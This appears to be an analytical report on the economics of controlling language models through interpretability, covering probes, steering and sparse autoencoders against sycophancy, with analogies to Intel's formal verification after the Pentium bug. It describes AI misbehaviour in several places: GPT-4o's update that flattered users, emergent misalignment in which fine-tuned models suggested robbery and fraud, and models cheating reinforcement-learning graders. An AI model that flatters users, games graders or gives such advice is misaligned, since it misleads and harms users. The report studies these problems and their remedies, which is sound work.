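# Will AI labs pay the upfront cost of controlling models through interpretability?

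## Two ways to change what a model does

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. The companies that build large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually correct bad behaviour without it, by rewriting the model's instructions or training the model further on examples of what they want. The other way is interpretability-based control, which means detecting, steering or correcting a behaviour by reading or changing the model's internal computations. Some tools for this cost little to set up. Others require a large investment before they fix any problems, and a company that already uses a cheaper method may never see a reason to spend the money.

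### Layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The computation runs through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published. For each token the model holds a list of numbers, 4,096 long in Llama's case, and each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step in a form that simplifies to:

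h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

Here h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms each token's list on its own. The numbers computed inside the layers are the model's activations, and they change with every input. The weights are the eight billion numbers that determine what each layer calculates, and only training changes them. Anyone who holds the weights can record the activations or overwrite them while the model runs. A business that rents a model over the internet usually can't do either, so the tools described below are mostly for the lab that built the model or for users of open models.

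### Fixing a flattering model from outside

A customer might tell a retailer's customer-service model that the warranty must cover a phone dropped in a lake, and the model might praise the customer's close reading of the terms and agree. Researchers call this tendency to side with users, whether or not they are right, sycophancy. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests several remedies on Llama, and its figures allow a rough comparison between them.

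The obvious first step is to try a prompt. The model's operator can place a standing instruction, the system prompt, before every conversation, and the retailer adds a line telling the model to skip the compliments and correct mistakes. This takes minutes and requires only the model. It adds to the cost of each conversation, because the model has to process the extra text, and longer instructions add more. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda (2025) also advised interpretability researchers to start with a prompt. Prompting had solved the last two problems that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had tried.

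Prompts can fail, and they can also do damage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff edited the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release to contain the harm, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A comparison by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) showed that the prompt before that edit had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. But in OpenAI's early assessment, much of the problem came from training. A new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Editing the prompt could mask the effects of that training but not undo them.

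Fine-tuning goes further because it continues training an existing model on chosen examples, which changes the weights. In ad hoc fine-tuning, developers collect examples to correct one fault, train on them, and start again when they find another. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, built a set of examples to reduce flattery. They took questions from public collections, added a user's false belief to each, and had Google's Gemini write one flattering reply and one straight reply. A judge model checked that each reply matched its label. The training examples then paired each leading question with its straight reply. The retailer would need similar examples, access to the weights (or a supplier that offers fine-tuning), and tests to run afterwards. The corrected model costs no more to run than the old one.

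A cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Suppose a layer multiplies its activations by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Low-rank adaptation trains two smaller matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the layer then uses W + BA. The developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4 per cent as many. Developers can choose a width other than 8, and after training they can add BA to W permanently so that the add-on doesn't increase the running cost.

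Both ways of changing a model can have side effects. O'Brien and colleagues applied an existing fine-tuning recipe for reducing flattery to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. On two-option questions about language-processing research, the share of flattering choices fell from 91 to 49 per cent, close to chance. But on a test of how readily a model goes along with delusional statements, the same recipe raised the score from 2.90 to 3.52, where higher is worse. A developer who had run only the first test would have called the repair a success. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-4o because it had no pre-release test that tracked flattery.

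### Fixing it from inside

The cheapest interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to detect one property. For the retailer's problem they would gather replies, label each as flattering or not, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) gives the usual formula:

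p = σ(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation in h by its own weight in w, adds the constant b, and uses σ to convert the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. A probe on one layer of Llama therefore has 4,097 numbers to learn, so it trains quickly. Using it adds a few thousand multiplications per token to the roughly 16 billion operations that Llama already performs.

A probe only flags a reply, so someone has to decide whether the system then blocks it, writes a new one or calls a human. The probe's accuracy also depends on the examples used to train it. In the replies that Bohacek and colleagues generated, the most flattering ones used polite words at three times the rate of the most dismissive ones, so a carelessly trained probe might detect politeness instead of flattery.

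Steering changes the behaviour itself. Developers add a vector, a list as long as the activations, to the activations while the model runs, or remove one, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In the formula of Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the new activations are

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α the strength. To get v they recorded activations on about 2,000 pairs of flattering and honest answers and took the average difference. They then tuned α on separate questions. This is somewhat more preparation than a probe needs, though the two overlap, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reuses directions from probes for steering. Ready-made vectors can save part of the work. Kelkar and colleagues also tried published vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which nobody had built with flattery in mind, and three of these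 achieved on average 68 per cent of the purpose-built vector's effect on one model and 98 per cent on another. They still had to tune the strength.

Pushing a model too strongly makes its output incoherent. One vector made Qwen 3 32B, an open Chinese model, repeat "the truth that is the truth" in a loop. Random vectors also lowered flattery on Qwen, so some of the apparent success there may come from disturbing the model in any way, not from the specific vector used. Settings also don't transfer well between models. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced flattery on Google's Gemma 2 27B, while subtracting them reduced it on Qwen.

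Unlike probes and steering vectors, a feature dictionary starts from the model itself rather than from a fault that somebody has already named. Building one is difficult because a single neuron, one position in a layer's list of numbers, often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

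A sparse autoencoder is a second network that developers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned set, called the feature dictionary. Its encoder turns Llama's 4,096 numbers into 65,536, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from the nonzero ones. In the autoencoder that Bohacek and colleagues used, about 91 features were active on an average input. Each feature still needs a description, which another language model typically writes after reading passages where the feature is active.

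To find the cause of flattery, Bohacek and colleagues had Llama rewrite its replies step by step, three steps towards flattery and three towards dismissiveness. They kept the features whose average activation never fell from one step to the next in either direction. Setting the flattery features to zero reduced flattery about as much as the best prompt did. The features' descriptions were less reliable. One feature was labelled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities", but was active on gushing lists of compliments. More seriously, the chosen features tracked gushing praise but showed no significant link to agreeing with the user's beliefs or leaving false assumptions uncorrected, perhaps because the generated replies contained little of either. So the retailer's model might stop complimenting the customer but still promise a free phone.

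This work depended on an autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had already trained and published. The researchers worked at layer 19 because that was the only layer of the model with a published Goodfire autoencoder. Its encoder and decoder together hold about 537 million weights (twice 4,096 × 65,536). Autoencoders of that size for all 32 layers would have some 17 billion weights, about twice as many as the model itself, and a developer would have to train them before knowing whether any of them helped with flattery.

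Running costs are a different matter. Bohacek and colleagues estimated the computation for each remedy, with a plain run of the model as 1.0:

| Remedy | Computation per reply |
|---|---|
| Probe | 1.0 |
| Steering vector | about 1.0 |
| Dictionary features switched off at one layer | about 1.1 |
| System prompt | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Second model that judges each reply | about 2 |

On these figures, a dictionary at a single layer costs no more to use than a prompt. The obstacle is the upfront cost, which a lab may not use the dictionary enough to recover.

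The inside and outside methods can also work together. O'Brien and colleagues used published autoencoders and a probe to find the roughly 3 per cent of MLP neurons most predictive of flattery, then fine-tuned only those neurons.

### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use the words differently. Nanda applies "mechanistic interpretability" to any work that draws on a system's internals to understand it better, and mentions probes alongside sparse autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field into reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, which includes probes, they start from a human concept and look for the part of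 the network that matches it. Barez and colleagues are stricter, and their survey counts a probe as mechanistic only once intervening on what it found has changed the model's behaviour. This requirement is sound, because a successful probe shows that information about flattery is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* raises a more practical objection about probes for deception. It argues that skipping the hard work of understanding a model only shifts effort from applying the probe to validating it. Before relying on such a probe, a lab has to show that it works on cases unlike its training examples. This is manageable for flattery because people can read the replies and judge, but deceptive replies may look innocent, so checking a deception probe could take far more work than building it.

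This disagreement reflects a wider split over the aims of interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding networks, arguing that this makes it much easier to find out what is going wrong.

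This report treats probes as interpretability because they read activations, but considers them separately from dictionaries. A team can build a probe for a single problem and accept the cost even if the probe is never used again. Building a dictionary for every layer makes sense only if the cost is spread across many problems, so the answer to whether labs will pay differs for the two.

### Formal verification and static analysis

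Software engineers had a similar choice to make long before language models existed. This short program works out a product's average rating from its total stars and its number of ratings:

```
def average_rating(total, count):
    if count < 0: return 0
    return total / count
```

Most software has always relied on testing and patching. Suppose a tester tries 20 stars from 5 ratings and gets 4, tries a negative count and gets 0, and approves the program. When the shop then lists a product that nobody has rated, the program divides by zero and crashes, and an engineer patches the second line to read `count <= 0`.

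Static analysis automatically searches program code for defects without running it. An analyser works out which values `count` can have when the program reaches the last line, finds that zero is one of them, and prints a warning before any customer sees a crash. Somebody has to build or buy the analyser first, but it can then check many programs. Its main drawback is false positives, which are warnings about things that aren't real problems. If the rest of the shop's software already skips unrated products, `count` is never zero, and an engineer wastes an hour investigating the warning.

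Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a written specification. Here the specification might require the function to return a number for all whole-number values of `total` and `count` between minus one million and one million. The proof fails for the original program when `count` is zero. It succeeds for the patched program because the second line returns 0 if `count` is zero or less, and the division has a result if `count` is 1 or more. These two cases cover about four trillion pairs of inputs without running the program. But an engineer must first write the specification, and for a program of realistic size the proof can take more work than the code. The proof also doesn't show that 0 is a sensible rating for a product nobody has rated, because the specification only requires the function to return a number.

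The two techniques are a good comparison for interpretability because both offered assurance for an upfront price to firms that could instead keep relying on their existing testing and patching, much as AI labs can now keep relying on prompts and fine-tuning. Interpretability offers less in one respect, because neither a probe nor a dictionary comes with a guarantee like that of a finished proof, which holds for every input that the specification covers.

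## When a fixed cost pays for itself

Whether an expensive tool such as a feature dictionary is worth building depends mostly on how often the lab will use it. The fixed cost, F, is what the lab must spend before the first use, for example to train the autoencoders, describe their features and write software that lets engineers work with them. The marginal cost is what each further fix adds. Write c_f for the cost of one fix by fine-tuning and c_i for the cost of one fix with the interpretability tools. Each use of the tools then saves the difference, and the break-even number, the number of fixes at which the savings have repaid the fixed cost, is

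N = F / (c_f − c_i)

As an illustration, if the tools cost $5 million and each fix costs $60,000 with fine-tuning but $10,000 with interpretability, the lab saves $50,000 per fix and breaks even after 100 fixes. If the lab replaces the model after six months and the tools become useless, it needs about 17 fixes a month to break even.

Six months may be too short a lifespan to assume. OpenAI is due to shut down an August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Over that period, a lab would need to make about six fixes a month to recover the upfront cost. But a lab has less reason to keep repairing a model once its successor is out.

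### Carry-over, failed fixes and large losses

A lab can reuse some of what it paid for when it moves to a new model. The software for recording activations and the labelled examples should still be useful, though the dictionary may need retraining. If the carry-over share, s, is the fraction of the spending that still works on the next model, each later model costs (1 − s)F to equip. With a share of 0.8 that is $1 million, so the lab needs only 20 fixes to break even on each later model. A lab that releases four models in two years would break even after 160 fixes in total, compared with 400 if it had to start from nothing each time.

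A share as high as 0.8 is far from certain, because Kelkar and colleagues' steering settings transferred poorly between Gemma and Qwen. But those models come from different developers, and successive models from one lab may have more in common.

Interpretability fixes can also fail. If each attempt works with probability q and the lab keeps trying until one succeeds, a successful fix takes 1/q attempts and costs c_i / q on average. When q is 0.5, that is $20,000, so the saving shrinks to $40,000 and the break-even number rises to 125.

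This calculation favors the tools because it assumes each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the dictionary has no feature for a fault, a second search won't find one either. A lab that tries once before turning to fine-tuning pays c_i every time and c_f only when the attempt fails, so it saves an average of q·c_f − c_i per fix. With the same figures, it saves $20,000 per fix and needs 250 fixes to recover the upfront cost. On either assumption, the tools never pay for themselves if q is at most c_i / c_f, which is one in six here.

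The last addition doesn't depend on the number of fixes. If the tools lower the probability of some large loss L by an amount p, they are worth pL even when nobody uses them for routine repairs, and the formula becomes

N = (F − pL) / (c_f − c_i)

Reducing the chance of a $200 million loss by one percentage point is worth $2 million, which lowers the break-even number of fixes from 100 to 60. For a loss of $475 million, the amount Intel set aside for the Pentium division bug, the same reduction would be worth $4.75 million and lower the break-even number to five. But nobody can measure a one-point change in the chance of a rare event, so advocates of the tools can make this estimate almost as large as they like, and a finance department can just as easily set it to zero.

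### What a fine-tuning fix costs

The training itself is cheap. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists late-2026 prices of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists $10 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training three times over on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses nine million tokens, which would cost $225 for GPT-4.1, $90 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $6 for Llama.

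Other services charge on a similar scale. Together AI charges no minimum, according to its *Pricing*, but it does charge for the tokens used to check the model during training. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that typical jobs on Tinker, another fine-tuning service, cost between $20 and about $330. Beam, which published the estimates, rents out competing hardware, but the totals follow from Tinker's listed rates.

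Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training favours the better ones, takes longer. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists o4-mini at $100 an hour, so its example four-hour job costs $400. If another model does the grading, the customer also pays for its tokens.

Good training examples can cost much more than the computing used to train on them. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang looked at SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Training it took $360 of computing. They estimated that its 600 expert annotations would have cost about $60,000, assuming $100 each. They noted that even if this estimate were ten times too high, the data would still cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

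Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them about the price of reinforcement learning tasks, each made up of an instruction and a grader. Most prices fell between $200 and $2,000 per task. At $200 each, 300 tasks would again cost $60,000. Interviewees also described many rounds of revision to stop models from cheating the graders.

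The two accounts seem to disagree about the wider industry. Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times spending on compute, whereas Barber and Denain expect labs to spend far more on compute than on training environments. Much of the gap arises because Zhu and Kang count only the compute for the final training runs of leading models, while Barber and Denain count all the compute a lab uses for research and development.

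A figure of $60,000 is therefore reasonable for a fix that needs experts, but much too high for the flattery fix described earlier, where AI models wrote and checked the examples.

The remaining cost is regression testing, or checking that a change hasn't damaged anything else. Automated tests are cheap to run. At OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, 10,000 test answers of 500 tokens each would cost $200, and having the same model read and grade them would add about $50. Staff time probably costs more, since people have to choose the tests, look into odd results and decide whether to release the model. Published fine-tuning prices leave out much of this. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't bill customers for the safety evaluations it runs on their finished models.

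The break-even number is very sensitive to all this. With the other figures as before:

| Cost of one fix by fine-tuning | Fixes needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $12,000 | 2,500 |
| $20,000 | 500 |
| $60,000 | 100 |
| $110,000 | 50 |

The tools save nothing on a fix that would cost less than $10,000 without them. If AI models write the training data and run the tests, many fixes could fall into that range. Automation could also make interpretability fixes cheaper, for example by having a model search the dictionary for relevant features, but it would increase the savings per fix only if it lowered c_i by more than c_f.

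Businesses that fine-tune a rented model face two further costs. Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the normal price for every query to a tuned version of Gemini 3 or later, even though tuning need not add any computation. Businesses also lose their tuned model when the provider retires the model it is based on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with customers' tuned versions.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, linked the closure to newer models needing less fine-tuning. Some demand remains, as Microsoft kept fine-tuning open for GPT-4o and cited hundreds of customers. But Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* had already reported in 2024 that the company's customers preferred to adjust prompts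 and move quickly to newer models. Goodfire was selling an alternative to fine-tuning, so it had an interest in that conclusion. If Goodfire was right, the case for interpretability is weaker too, because each fault that a better prompt or the next model removes leaves one fewer fix over which to spread F.

### When a fix breaks something else

Fine-tuning can have consequences that its price doesn't reflect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) followed up this discovery.

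Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how widely the effect occurs. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer each question three times, once correctly, once with obvious errors and once with subtle errors. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave every copy 44 test prompts. They used a grading model to flag responses that showed an intent to harm or control people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

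Training the model on incorrect answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers.

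No lab would repair a fault by training on 6,000 wrong answers, so the experiments that mix right and wrong answers are a better guide to the risk. In sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only at 75 per cent. A lab would have to be very careless to let that many errors through. But clean data doesn't fully protect a model. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after only five to ten steps of training on ordinary human-written data.

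The study also gives some support to paying for a dictionary. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One, which they called the "toxic persona", normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it improved the misaligned copies. More usefully for a lab, its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the 44 prompts still showed no misalignment. The value of this early warning belongs in the pL term.

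But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and a small amount of fine-tuning then reversed most of the damage. About 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour fell but stayed above their original level.

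Later work suggests labs might be able to predict some of these side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies across test questions, and that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict which answers would go wrong afterwards. If such predictions are also accurate outside research settings, a lab could decide before training what to retest afterwards.

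In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested the update's changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model flattering. Repeated fixes generally carry this risk, because ten changes can interact in 45 pairs and few labs would test every pair. Steering several features at once could cause the same problem.

Some expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released it anyway. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

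OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and to let some users try updates early. These precautions make every later fine-tuning fix more expensive, which slightly strengthens the case for interpretability. But interpretability should get credit only for preventing losses that cheaper tests would miss. A probe might have caught the flattery, but so might a short list of questions designed to elicit it.

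### Why a firm might wait

American farmers faced a similar decision about the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. It had been on sale since the 1830s, but farmers were slow to buy it. In "The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest" (1966), Paul David divided the yearly cost of owning a reaper by the wages it saved per acre to find the smallest area of grain on which the machine paid for itself. In the early 1850s this threshold was about 46 acres, more than most farms planted. As wages rose relative to the price of a reaper, the threshold fell to about 35 acres and sales took off.

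The same break-even calculation applies to an AI lab, with fixes in place of acres. It makes sense for a lab with few faults to correct to keep fine-tuning.

Later historians partly confirmed David's account. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (Pomfret, 1976) added the distribution of farm sizes to David's model and reproduced the reaper's slow start and rapid spread between 1850 and 1870. Improvements in the machine's design explained more of the spread than larger harvests or changes in wages and prices did. If interpretability follows the same pattern, more reliable tools will increase adoption more than growth in the number of faults will.

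Olmstead and Rhode (1995) were more critical in *Beyond the Threshold*, finding that a surprisingly large number of the early buyers had small farms. Local markets and cooperative arrangements let farmers share a reaper's services, so a single farm's acreage mattered less than David had assumed. AI developers can share interpretability tools too. Bohacek and colleagues avoided the largest part of the fixed cost by using Goodfire's published autoencoder, although this only works for models with public weights.

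A lab above the threshold may still have good reason to wait. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that the option to wait is valuable when a firm can't recover its spending, is unsure about future conditions and can postpone the decision. A firm that invests now gives up that option, so the investment has to earn enough to cover the option's value as well as its own cost.

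Suppose that a lab makes 40 fixes on each model, so that $5 million tools save it $2 million per model, and that it plans five models in a row. There is an even chance that it will change its architecture after the first model and make the tools worthless. Otherwise they carry over in full. If the lab builds the tools now, it gains $5 million if the architecture stays the same and loses $3 million if it changes, an average gain of $1 million. If it waits until the second model, it builds them only if the architecture has stayed the same, and gains $3 million over the four remaining models. If the architecture has changed, it spends nothing. The average gain from waiting is $1.5 million, so the lab should wait even though building now would be profitable on average.

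Waiting is less worthwhile if the lab learns nothing by it. A lab will find out about its own next architecture in any case, but it won't learn whether a dictionary can correct the faults it cares about unless somebody builds one. The lab could partly test this on a single layer for a fraction of F. While it waits, the lab also risks any large loss that the tools would have prevented.

The lab also pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that competitive firms will invest too little in research because they can't keep all of its value. Suppose a $5 million project would save the lab that funds it $4 million and save rivals who read the published results another $3 million. The project is worth doing for the industry as a whole, but no single lab will do it. Keeping the results secret doesn't help much, because the first lab would still save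 only $4 million and every rival would have to repeat the work.

The public is in a similar position to the rivals. When a model gives dangerous advice, the user may suffer most of the harm, but L in the lab's calculation includes only the lab's own losses, such as lost customers, legal costs and damage to its reputation. Liability rules and public funding can narrow this gap.

### The advantage of a very large lab

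These arguments apply less strongly to the biggest companies. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and $5 million is less than 0.03 per cent of that. They also mention a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning environments. A lab this large can afford several failed interpretability projects, so uncertainty about any one of them should worry it less. Its large market share also lets it keep more of the industry-wide benefit.

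Scale helps most when a tool saves money on every query. At OpenAI's standard price, it costs a tenth of a cent to have GPT-6.2 Sol read and check a 500-token reply. Checking it with a probe costs almost nothing. If a probe could fully replace the model that checks replies, a $5 million monitoring system would pay for itself after five billion replies. A lab with 500 million weekly users who each receive ten replies a week would reach that number in one week. A small competitor that sends five million replies a week would need 19 years.

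When a dictionary is used to correct faults, having more users increases its savings less, because the savings depend on the number of distinct faults. Ten times as many users will find more faults, but many will report the same one.

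## Chip makers after the Pentium division bug

In 1994 Intel lost $475 million over an arithmetic error that few of its customers would have noticed. Over the next fifteen years it built up a permanent team to prove its arithmetic circuits correct, at a high upfront cost. No regulator required this, whereas aircraft makers have to satisfy certification rules.

### Five wrong entries in a table

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486. The 486 worked out one binary digit of the answer at each step, much like long division at school. The Pentium worked out two, by looking up the next part of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. Each lookup gave a whole number from −2 to 2, and the negative numbers let the chip correct an earlier guess that was slightly too high. In decimal, for example, it could reach 29 by guessing 3 for the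 tens and then −1 for the units.

Some guesses were too far out to correct. Let r be the current remainder divided by the divisor, and q the number from the table. Each step calculates

r′ = 4(r − q)

and the method works only while r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If r is 2.6, the table should give 2, which makes the next r 2.4. In five places the table gave 0 instead of 2. With r at 2.6, a 0 makes the next r 10.4, and the chip can't get back into range. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, gave readers a test to try in a spreadsheet. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying by 3,145,727 again should return the original number, but a faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579.

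Intel blamed a script that left out entries when loading the table into the chip's design. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors visible under a microscope, disputes this. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that matches a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end.

Testing missed the flaw because the chip almost never reached the five bad entries. Only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong. Before a chip exists, engineers have to test a simulation of it, which is extremely slow. Each division took the Pentium about 39 clock cycles, so nine billion divisions would take about 350 billion cycles. Years later, the Pentium 4 team had several thousand computers but simulated only about 238 billion cycles for the whole chip, according to Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*.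 A finished Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would make an error roughly once an hour, and Intel's testers found the flaw in mid-1994, when the chip was already on sale.

### The cost of the flaw

Intel considered the problem trivial and quietly corrected the design. That autumn the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in his work on prime numbers and told others about them. Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. This policy angered people far more than the flaw had, and on 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. Eight days later Intel (1994) announced that it would exchange the chip for any concerned owner. In its 1994 annual report, Intel reported a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and scrapped stock.

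Gwennap's article, which still described the restricted policy, had forecast that replacements would probably cost less than $10 million. It explained the flaw's mechanism and frequency in detail, but its forecast was too low by a factor of almost 50 because the loss depended on how the public and IBM reacted. An AI lab faces the same difficulty in estimating L, the large loss in the break-even formula.

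The repair was cheap by comparison. Intel filled every unused entry in the table with a 2, which also simplified the circuit's pattern and cut the number of rows in use by about a third. Nearly all of the expense came from chips Intel had already made.

### Checking every input at once

The Pentium's longest number format has 80 bits, so two numbers can form 2^160 different pairs, which is too many to test. Intel instead used symbolic simulation, in which engineers feed a simulated circuit variables rather than ones and zeros. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, its output is the formula "a and b".

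*Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022) illustrates this with a circuit that combines two eight-bit numbers using OR. Ordinary testing would need 65,536 runs to try every pair. Symbolic simulation needs only one run, which uses eight variables for each number and produces a formula such as "a3 or b3" for each output. Software compares these formulas with the specification, and if they match, the circuit is correct for all 65,536 pairs.

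The formulas can become too large for a computer to handle, especially in multiplication and division, so engineers break the operation into parts. For a divider like the Pentium's, they could prove that if r is within range before a step, it is still within range after it, whatever the divisor. Since r starts within range, it stays there through every step. The faulty table would have failed this check at the missing entries, even if real calculations rarely reached them.

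Floating-point units, the circuits that handle numbers with fractional parts, suited the method well. Since 1985, an industry standard had defined the correct result of each basic operation down to the last digit. The circuits are also fairly self-contained, because numbers go in and a result comes out a few cycles later. Control logic, where many operations interact, is harder to verify. For one later processor, engineers had to supply about 800 facts about the circuit's internal state and prove that they always held.

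### From a research project to a permanent team

Intel's first large verification effort covered the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro, which went on sale in 1995. It was essentially a one-off research project, though engineers reran its proofs on later versions of the chip. For the Pentium 4, launched in 2000, Intel moved verification into the organisation that developed the chip. Bentley's team accumulated more than 10,000 proofs and reran them as the design changed.

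The proofs found just over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that Intel recorded before it sent the Pentium 4 for manufacture. Bentley believed that no other method in use before manufacture would have caught about 20 of them. He thought that two of these, one in multiplication and one in addition, could each have led to another recall. He may have exaggerated the danger of the multiplication bug, which random inputs would trigger some 50 billion times less often than the division flaw, but real calculations don't use random numbers. Intel soon reran the saved proofs on the first chip derived from the Pentium 4 and found another complex floating-point bug.

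Intel later found new uses for the same infrastructure. After researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two security weaknesses in processors, Bar Kama and Kaivola used it to search for places where data could leak (*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, 2021). Nobody had planned for this use when Intel built the tools, so a forecast made in the 1990s would have understated their value.

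### Replacing tests on the Core i7

The clearest evidence on cost comes from Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. The execution cluster is the part of the processor that carries out calculations, and in the Core i7 it handled more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. For each one, the team proved a statement of the form

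stated conditions ⇒ result = spec(instruction, inputs)

where spec is the formal definition of what the instruction should do. They still used ordinary simulation for early checks and some stress testing. But they dropped the main stage of testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until they have covered most of them.

The proofs took about 20 person-years. Five to eight people worked on them at any time, roughly as many as on a normal testing team for such a cluster, or perhaps slightly more. A new processor design usually occupied more than 500 engineers for two or three years, so the proofs were a small part of the total effort.

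Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel fixed them before full production. One occurred when two threads (programs running side by side on the same core) changed a setting at the same moment, and the circuit stored one thread's value for both. Full-chip testing caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. Of the five bugs, three were missed because the specifications were incorrect and two because the team hadn't finished the proofs in time.

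No other cluster let fewer bugs through to manufactured chips. The project shows that proofs could replace most of the testing at a similar cost. It doesn't establish that proofs work better than testing, because the clusters differ in difficulty and Kaivola and colleagues worked on the project themselves.

It was important for the economics that proofs replaced testing. When Intel had added proofs to a full testing programme, the tests found most of the bugs and got most of the credit. A small verification effort then found nothing new, and a thorough one found only a few extra bugs at great expense. Using both methods on the same part of a design hardly reduced testing, because testers still had to cover the verified features to have a chance of finding unforeseen problems. An AI lab could have the same problem with a feature dictionary. The saving in the break-even formula, c_f − c_i,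 exists only if the lab stops paying for the fine-tuning the dictionary is meant to replace.

### Adoption across the industry

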